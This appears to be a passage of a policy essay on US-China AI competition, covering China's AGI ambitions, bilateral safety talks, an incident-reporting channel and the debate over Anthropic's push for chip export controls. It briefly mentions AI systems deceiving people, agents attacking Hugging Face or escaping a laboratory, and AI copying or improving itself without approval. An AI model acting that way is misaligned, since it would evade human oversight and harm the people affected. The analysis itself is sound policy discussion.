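The strongest evidence for this view is that China's leading companies let anyone download many of their best models. A government that expected those models to bring it world domination would be unlikely to allow this. But releasing models openly also suits a country that is behind, because it attracts users and outside help, and Beijing could end the practice at any time.

Beijing's published plans are mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no target for AGI. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the Chinese see "no single race, but multiple races", including in manufacturing and robotics. The introduction to an essay by the political economist Di in *China's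 AI Strategy* likewise describes the leadership as preferring specific uses of AI to a costly bet on superintelligence. Di himself expects America's "AI bubble" to burst, and someone who believes that has little reason to copy the American strategy.

Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive gave a speech in Hangzhou in front of a screen that read "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. A year later Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs (2026) collects these remarks in *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post. His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

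That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company can start an intelligence explosion without wanting superintelligence. It only has to hand more and more of its research to AI to save money, and a company short of staff and chips has strong reason to do so.

In January 2025 Chinese state investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), much less than American companies spend on data centres. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese companies also have much less private funding than American ones. OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion at the time, about forty times as much as a leading publicly listed Chinese AI company.

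### Restraint or a shortage of chips

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, doubts that China has chosen to hold back. His account suggests that it is unable to race. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists were impressed by Claude Mythos Preview "to the point of despair", and that the heads of leading laboratories complained of too little compute. Some had said they might never catch up.

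China's present behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with more chips, because a lack of interest and a lack of chips would look much the same from outside. One way to tell them apart is to look at what China buys when it has the choice. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it could buy with a licence. A government that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would presumably take every H200 it could get. Bessent's explanation was that China wanted to build up its own chip industry, which suggests that it is preparing for a long competition, though a stronger chip industry would also leave it better able to race for superintelligence later.

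Sheehan says that many people in the American AI community are so sure AGI will transform the world that they can't believe China isn't pursuing it, and wonder whether there is a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Nobody can rule this out, but such a programme would need many chips, and China's most prominent laboratories are known to be short of them.

How quickly China could change its mind matters more. The Soviet Union had only a small atomic programme until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to make it a crash programme. A dramatic American success in AI could have the same effect in Beijing. So the evidence supports Rendall and his co-authors about the present, but gives America little assurance about the months after a breakthrough, when an agreement would matter most.

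### How seriously China takes loss of control

Several of China's most prominent AI scientists share the coordination side's fears. Andrew Yao, who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. He had also signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, as MIRI notes. On a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe.

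MIRI collects statements of this kind because it wants a treaty, so its collection isn't evidence of how common such views are in China. Publication in state media is better evidence that they are at least acceptable. In February 2026 a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, interviewed Zeng about why safety should come first. China Daily published excerpts as *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026), with a note that the views weren't necessarily its own. A Chinese scientist can evidently argue for slower development in an official newspaper, but that doesn't mean the government agrees with him.

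Chinese and Western scientists have also met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, Yao, Yoshua Bengio and others agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A "fully self-training" model could cross that line, depending on how much of its training people still approved. Two months later in Seoul, Zhipu and American companies signed voluntary commitments that included a promise not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its severe risks below limits they had set. Zhipu's later ambition doesn't necessarily break that promise, but outsiders would need to know the company's risk limits and test results to judge.

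Few Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading laboratories were found to have published any, though that figure predates the Chinese models of 2026. It also understates how much outsiders know, because anyone can test a model they can download. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework with warning thresholds for several dangers, including loss of control. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed the most serious thresholds.

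Chinese law gives the government more control over releases than American law does. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. The tests mostly cover what a chatbot says, such as whether it encourages people to overthrow the state. The rules also exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin. A Chinese standards committee included loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025, but the framework is voluntary.

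The government could certainly restrain its companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before what would have been the largest listing in history. In 2021 Beijing banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which wiped out most of a large industry. These cases show that the party will destroy a great deal of private wealth, but not that it would give up a technology it considers important to national power.

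Official warnings about AI have become more direct. On 16 November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI in an intelligence explosion could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan judged this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article didn't call for slowing AI development, and it may have expressed only the journal's view.

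The head of the Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). His words are harder to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. As the head of an intelligence agency, he could have been thinking of foreign hackers and political unrest as much as AI that escapes control.

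### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in November 2023, when Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. They agreed to hold talks, and a large American delegation went to Geneva in 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally views any American proposal to limit a technology "as being a trap".

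The suspicion is understandable, since America was already restricting China's access to chips. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (July 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander also attribute the failure to the make-up of the delegations. They want each country to send senior officials and real technical experts. They would also leave export controls out of the talks and have the two sides only exchange technical practices, not negotiate an agreement.

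In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up anything it wanted, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission. Sullivan still valued the agreement because it showed that the two governments could work together on AI, and he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks. He said the administration didn't seem particularly interested.

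That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how well AI could break into computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that both governments were alarmed and had quietly discussed an emergency channel. In late April an American delegation spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control over AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that the visitors found areas of agreement. Singer (2026) thought the conditions for talks were much better than in 2024.

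Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. Bessent said the aim was to agree on best practices for keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. In comments quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, he linked the talks to the American lead, saying "the Chinese are substantially behind us". This somewhat supports Anthropic's claim that such a lead makes China more willing to talk. But the lead was no smaller when the Geneva talks failed, and the alarm over Mythos seems to have made more difference.

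Some Americans also worry about negotiating with China while the United States is ahead. The Los Angeles Times points out that in past talks on trade and cybersecurity, Beijing used its weaker position to win concessions that Washington later regretted. An equal limit on both countries would seem unfair to China, which would never catch up, but Americans would see a looser limit for China as giving up their lead.

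### The incident channel

Xi came to Washington in late September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. Another exchange was to follow by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The government uses "super intelligence" broadly, so the dialogue's name doesn't commit anyone to discussing machines far more capable than people. Two days after Xi returned home, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still called it an "artificial intelligence" dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

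Loss of control may still come up. Bessent said the two countries could discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, as well as the spread of cyber and biological weapons. That is a real change from the agenda of the Geneva talks two years earlier.

An incident channel would be useful if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and shut down a hospital in Shanghai. Without a call from Washington, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share, and assign technical staff to the job.

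This would make an accident less likely to cause a war, but neither country would have to develop AI more slowly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He thinks China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either side to make concessions. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) likewise reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups the summit created.

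### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The meeting was friendly, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to involve people in any military decision that uses AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being. If both countries keep to this, it extends the 2024 agreement well beyond nuclear weapons. But neither country could easily check what the other's military software does, and an officer who approves whatever a machine recommends would satisfy the rule. The Straits Times also quotes Bessent as saying that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition",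 and he still wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

Trump went further, saying that he and Xi had agreed at the meeting to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, although in September he had said that a smart president was all the country needed to control it. jacquesthibs observes that China's account of the meeting is short and adds little. The leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Trump said that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

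By the end of November 2026, three years of talks had produced two promises about the military use of AI, a dialogue, and a plan for reporting accidents. Nothing either government had agreed to would stop a company from training a more capable model.

CISS researchers see the military promises as something to build on. One essay calls the agreement on nuclear weapons a "solid foundation" for the next stage. Another suggests organising the talks around three kinds of risk: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced AI, and wider effects on society. The history of arms control gives this gradual approach some support, since the 1987 missile treaty followed decades of more limited agreements. But governments don't have that long if an intelligence explosion is only a few years away.

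### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei asked companies to slow down. Two days later, a reporter asked Guo about the request. Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Many people read this as a refusal to slow down.

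The Chinese report, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026), is more ambiguous. It includes the reporter's question, which mentioned both the slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. Guo's phrase, which Xinhua's English service translated as "fear-mongering", means something closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". He might have been objecting to stories about the danger of AI, the danger of China, or both. He did not say whether China would slow down if America did, and the reporter hadn't asked him.

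The *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, was more explicit about its objections. Business Standard reports that it called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. The essay asked for both a slowdown and continued chip restrictions, so Guo's answer is poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to a proposal that treated the two countries equally.

Beijing's proposals also fit badly with a slowdown. At the BRICS summit that month, Xi called for a global framework for governing AI, and China proposed an open-source AI community for the group's members, according to The Tribune's *China urges open, inclusive AI development amid US national security concerns*. Free models benefit poorer countries, but nobody can recall a model once people around the world have copied it, so releasing powerful models makes any later limit on their use much harder to enforce.

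Two weeks after Guo's answer, Liu Chong made a more useful suggestion. Liu is a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank connected to China's Ministry of State Security. His proposal appeared in the *South China Morning Post*, and Choi's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* summarises it in Korean. Liu wants the two countries to agree on shared terms for the risks of AI even if their competition gets worse. The countries would decide how much independent action by an AI is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training.

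Liu's proposal stands out because, in the last item, he accepts that stopping might sometimes be right. He would avoid fixed red lines and adjust the response as the danger changes. Neither country would have to share its models' parameters or adopt the other's industrial policy. He also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, since many of their best models are closed to outsiders.

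Liu has a point about closed models, but Chinese companies have published few safety results of their own, and a downloadable model reveals little about how its developer trained it. Flexible limits would also be easier to dispute than fixed ones, since each government could decide that the time to stop had come for its rival but not yet for itself. His institute's connection to the security ministry suggests that officials probably thought the idea worth raising publicly, but because Liu was speaking as a researcher, they could easily drop it.

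### America by the same standard

From China's side, the evidence on whether America would restrain itself looks just as mixed. President Trump rejected the calls to slow down, and Rendall and his co-authors write that his administration has shown little concern for alignment while pursuing "global AI dominance". In May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. American laboratories, unlike Chinese ones, also have both the chips and the declared intention to automate AI research.

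Others, by contrast, have expertise or an audience but not the power to decide. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to a warning from Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, that people might lose control of a superintelligence. An American who dismisses Zeng Yi because he doesn't speak for Beijing should expect a Chinese official to dismiss Ansari on the same grounds.

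America does better when judged by what companies have done. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, and OpenAI cancelled a release. But the companies acted for their own reasons and could choose differently next time. The American government has relied on a voluntary accord. The Chinese government can legally stop a release, but it has used that power mainly to control what chatbots say.

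Each government can therefore point to the other's conduct as a reason not to hold back, and in a trust dilemma that can keep both racing. On Katzke and Futerman's numbers, an 11% chance of Chinese restraint is enough for America to hold back, and the evidence so far can't rule out a chance that high. But if being left behind were much worse than a joint race, America would need a 72% chance, which the evidence can't establish.

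### What would count as restraint

A government's statements are weak evidence that it will restrain its AI development, because it can easily make them while intending to race. An action is stronger evidence if a government that intended to race would be unwilling to take it. By this test, China's agreement to talk is weak evidence, since talking doesn't require it to give anything up and might win it relief from chip controls. America's offer to discuss best practices is weak evidence for the same reason, as long as its laboratories keep their lead and don't slow down.

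The incident channel offers an early and fairly modest test of good faith. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American company and Beijing reported it before the Americans found out, Beijing would be admitting an embarrassing failure and revealing something about its own systems. Washington could pass the same test by telling Beijing about a serious failure that an American company had kept secret. If both governments reported only what newspapers had already published, the channel would provide little evidence of good faith.

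A rule covering AI that companies use internally would be stronger evidence that a government was willing to restrain frontier AI. China could extend its registration system to models that a laboratory uses for its own research, and require approval before AI took over most of that research. The United States could pass a law like the one Amodei proposed in November. Either measure would slow work that could help the country win a race, so a government that expected to race would have a strong reason to refuse.

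The clearest evidence of restraint would be a government stopping one of its own leading companies because of the risk of losing control of an AI system. For instance, Beijing might delay Zhipu's self-training model until outsiders had tested it, or Washington might order OpenAI to suspend a training run that the company wanted to continue. The rival would need to verify that the work had stopped. Even then, one delay wouldn't prove that the government would do the same when the stakes were higher.

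If China trained no very large models while it lacked the chips to do so, that wouldn't show restraint, and neither would an American pause that lasted only until a company had repaired its safeguards. If China's laboratories suddenly stopped releasing their best models and the state moved their chips and researchers into one secret project, that would look much more like a race than anything China has done so far. An American Manhattan Project for AGI would look like a race to Beijing too.

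How willing either government is to accept these drawbacks depends on what it believes about alignment. Officials who think engineers will solve the problem in time will see a delay as helping the rival. Those who doubt it have the selfish reason to stop that Tegmark relies on. This gives Liu's proposal a practical use. If the two governments wrote down now what evidence would lead them to halt training, before either had a system that met that standard, each would find it harder to change the standard later when its own company was ahead.

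## The dispute over Anthropic's campaign for chip export controls

While the two governments talked, the United States kept restricting China's purchases of advanced chips. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter restrictions since at least January 2025. Critics who favor coordination with China say the campaign intensifies the race that Anthropic claims to fear, but many people who oppose racing also want the restrictions.

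### How the controls work

The main controls date from October 2022. Washington had already restricted sales to particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei, but *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the new rules as a decisive shift towards restricting the compute behind frontier AI. Companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to export chips above a certain performance level to China. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for the Chinese market, and BIS then restricted those as well. A licence requirement for one of them, the H20, led Nvidia to take a multibillion-dollar charge on its inventory.

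China could do without American chips if it could make good ones itself, so the United States also restricts China's access to chipmaking equipment. It can't do this alone, because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the machines. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the US government has worked with the Dutch and Japanese governments since 2022 to keep critical equipment out of China.

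Chips can also reach Chinese companies through other countries. A dealer in Malaysia might buy them legally and resell them, or a data centre there might rent them out over the internet. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to prevent this with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide. The rule favoured 18 close partners and capped what data-centre operators could import into many other countries. Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May, but that month BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

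### H200s and overseas data centres

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is less powerful than Nvidia's newest chips but much better than the H20. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Until then, BIS's default had been to refuse such sales. Under a January 2026 rule, it considers each application on its merits, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

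The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that the licences bar sales to China that would delay American orders or exceed half of equivalent sales to American users, and require buyers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The American government also takes 25% of the price, which some commentators think is illegal, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026).

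On 16 November 2026, BIS tightened the rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that it knows will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By MIRI's figures, 750 H100s would take about 16 days to reach the training limit in its draft treaty. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough to train a modest model without the chip supplier needing a licence, but not enough to keep up with frontier models.

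The rule counts linked data centres together. It also covers chips already in place, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out, so a data centre in Thailand that takes on a large Chinese customer may need permission to keep serving it. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Exporters already needed licences for about 40 countries, and Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

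### What Anthropic asked for

In January 2025 the success of DeepSeek's R1 model persuaded many people that the controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips, far more than DeepSeek had. If China couldn't get them, he wrote, only America and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. He asked for stronger controls, including on chips that DeepSeek had been able to buy legally.

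That March, Anthropic urged the White House to keep strict controls on chips and to test AI systems for national-security risks, according to Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review. In April it commented in support of the diffusion rule, which let a country in the middle tier buy about 1,700 H100s without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit and more money for enforcement, but it also wanted countries with secure data centres to be able to buy more. BIS abandoned the rule two weeks later.

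Anthropic had long refused to serve customers in China. In September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere in the world that Chinese companies owned by a majority, such as a subsidiary in Singapore. Three months later it asked Congress to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry. The request came from Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, made four recommendations:

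- keep strict controls on chips and refuse to sell China anything like the H200;
- tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, together with America's allies;
- restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips and to leading AI models;
- agree with allies on voluntary standards for trustworthy AI.

Chhabra called chipmaking equipment America's most durable leverage. A full set of machines lets a country make its own chips for years, whereas smuggling in a chip gains it only that chip. He thought relaxing the chip controls might come to look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. Trump approved the H200 sales later that month.

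In January 2026 Amodei compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He was mocking the argument that America wins when the rest of the world relies on its technology. The comparison is exaggerated, since an H200, unlike a nuclear weapon, might only be used for something harmless, such as answering homework questions. But Amodei expects chips to produce a country of geniuses that could fight wars, and for someone who believes this, the harmless uses don't make the sale safe.

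Anthropic published its paper on two scenarios for 2028 on 14 May 2026. That evening Trump and Xi attended a state dinner in Beijing, pictured in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* says the timing was no coincidence. Anthropic asked the US government to stop chip smuggling, close the gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres, make clear that unauthorised distillation is illegal, and promote American AI abroad.

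The November rule did much of what Anthropic wanted on foreign data centres, though it left the H200 policy in place. Whether the campaign influenced the rule is unclear. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work.

### Does the campaign help cause the race?

In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues published *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper about technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed AI race with China. One of the colleagues, Yi-Ling Liu, drew on the paper for her Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. She describes how the industry promotes the race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. She also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposed safety regulation because he considered Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

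Anthropic's language about China can have the same effect in Beijing as the language of those who use China as an excuse to avoid regulation, even though Anthropic wants regulation. Chhabra told the senators that the Chinese Communist Party sought "run-the-table dominance" and that the race was America's to lose. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably conclude that America meant to use AI to dominate China, and recommend a crash programme in response. American officials would then cite the programme as proof that they had been right about China. Triolo calls the arms race this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. He points out that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

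Anthropic replies that the competition exists whatever Americans call it. In its May paper, it objects to the word "race", although Chhabra had used it repeatedly five months earlier. It also notes that China began investing heavily in chipmaking years before America imposed the controls. Chhabra cited an April 2025 speech in which Xi told the party's leaders to "face up to the gap" in core technologies and seize the initiative in AI.

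This evidence shows that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. It is much weaker evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence, which Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts, as do Rendall and colleagues. Xi also gave his speech two and a half years after the main controls began, so they may partly explain his urgency.

Amodei's better answer to the charge that he has abandoned his 2017 warning is that a close race is the most dangerous kind, and the controls are meant to widen the gap. This position is consistent, but it depends on the controls setting China back by more than they spur it to speed up.

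### Do the controls ruin safety talks?

Triolo argues that worldwide safety rules cannot work without China, and that America's controls have blocked progress towards them. The failed Geneva talks of 2024 give his argument some support, because the Chinese delegates there soon turned to export controls. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations also favours talks. He argues, as he discussed in an interview with The Wire China, that the controls have failed and that the two countries should reach an agreement on AI safety, as America and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons.

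Critics on AI risk forums have added two objections. One is that controls could make an equal agreement harder for America to accept. If both countries had to stop at the same level, America would give up more progress the further ahead it was. The Soviet Union and America signed their main arms treaties only after the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up. The other objection is that America might use its lead to race ahead, discover that it couldn't safely go further, and then urgently need China's cooperation after years of trying to hold China back.

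Anthropic replies, as it did in its May paper, that a large American lead makes talks more likely to succeed. But none of the four recommendations Chhabra made the previous December involved talking to China.

Contrary to the strongest version of the objection, the controls haven't prevented the two governments from talking. Trump and Xi hardly discussed chip controls at their May summit but agreed to revive talks on AI, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). In November, three days after BIS announced its new rule, they promised to keep people involved in military decisions. The controls may still prevent agreements that require either country to give up much, since nothing agreed so far does.

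MLex suggests that the silence about chips came from Beijing feeling less need for relief, because it was making faster progress towards self-sufficiency. This is awkward for both sides. If it is right, the controls anger China less than the critics fear, but America also can't get much in return for lifting them.

### Does Anthropic gain from them?

Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, and every measure it asks for would hurt them. Chhabra said that his proposed safety standards would naturally strengthen the preference for American models in allied countries. Anthropic also needs enormous numbers of chips, and chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are easier for American companies to get. The H200 licences require exporters to certify that they won't delay American orders, which suggests that the government saw a real conflict between selling chips to China and supplying American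 buyers.

The coordination side sees this as a familiar pattern, in which people with a stake in an arms race exaggerate the foreign threat. An AI company also has a reason to prefer the view that the main danger is another country's AI to the view that its own AI is dangerous too. People who oppose racing are not the only ones hostile to Anthropic's motives. A columnist for the conservative outlet The Daily Wire accused the company of using real risks from China to justify regulation that would entrench its dominance.

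Anthropic answers that its policy on Chinese-owned customers put national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest", as Chhabra told the Senate. The company did turn away paying customers, but some of them might have used Claude to train competing models, so the policy may also protect its profits in the longer term. Controls can also hurt Anthropic. American Action Forum reports that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to the company's most advanced models.

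Anthropic's interest is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them false. Nvidia has an equally large interest in selling to China and argues the opposite. A more useful test is whether Chinese companies say they need the chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". It also says the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media.

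### Opponents of racing who want the controls

Shakeel Hashim, one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, edits the newsletter Transformer. Its article *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* warned readers about a series of Chinese announcements in September 2025 that suggested China no longer needed Nvidia. Doubting those announcements doesn't commit anyone to supporting the controls, but it shows that a person can reject the story of a race and still think that the chips matter.

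Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project support the controls, but neither wants America to race China. Mowshowitz also opposed the H200 sales, though he rejects Amodei's adversarial framing.

The controls slow China's laboratories, but it is less clear whether they delay superintelligence worldwide. TSMC can make only so many advanced chips, and if Nvidia can't sell them to Chinese companies, it will probably sell them to American ones, which are already closer to superintelligence. Someone who thinks either country would lose control of its AI gains time from the controls only if the extra chips speed up the American companies less than expected, or if those companies use their lead to slow down.

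Keeping China behind might also allow time for diplomacy. If Chinese laboratories couldn't soon overtake American ones, the US government would have less to fear from a pause while it negotiated. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that is ahead is more willing to join a pause than one that is level with its rival, but a country that is behind is less willing. So the controls might make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

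A better reason, for someone who wants a halt, is that export controls and a treaty need many of the same mechanisms. The researcher Haydn Belfield has called the controls the beginnings of a nonproliferation regime for AI chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper also points out that the controls depend on governments knowing where a chip is, who is using it and for what, but don't provide a way to find out.

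Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine how governments could introduce checks on all three within about a year, and suggest that these checks could also help monitor international agreements. Preventing smuggling would also leave treaty inspectors with fewer chips to find. Congress has considered the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised places, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

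However, export controls check only what other countries do with American chips. Under a treaty, American companies would have to accept the same checks. China might also distrust a system Washington designed to enforce restrictions on it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors. If America wants to reuse the system for a treaty, it will probably have to let Chinese engineers help rebuild it.

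### If superintelligence is far away

Some people outside both camps think the case for the controls depends on when superintelligence will arrive. Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that much of chip policy depends on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off. Brookings considered the question a month later. If superintelligence were close and needed the best American chips, a blockade of a few years might give America a permanent advantage. If it weren't, the controls would cut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and help Chinese chipmakers replace them.

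The Brookings commentary concluded that progress had levelled off and that Trump was probably right to loosen the rules. The judgement about progress proved mistaken. That April, the makers of Firefox used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs than they had fixed in all of 2025. But the conditional argument doesn't depend on that judgement, and Amodei accepts much of it, since he assumes in his own case for the controls that powerful AI will arrive before China catches up in chipmaking.

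People who favor selling chips to China sometimes argue that sales keep it dependent on America. Chhabra replied that Beijing would buy American chips only until its own industry could replace them. China's small orders for the H200 suggest that he was right about its intentions, and that China will eventually build its own chips whether or not America sells to it.

Triolo says in The Cairo Review that the controls have already cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars and led China to restrict exports of rare earths, while the advantage they are supposed to protect is speculative. Sullivan considers the controls most valuable if superintelligence is near, but Triolo thinks they would be most dangerous then, because Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, to stop American companies from building it first.

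Sullivan's case for a blockade also assumes that America could control the superintelligence it built.
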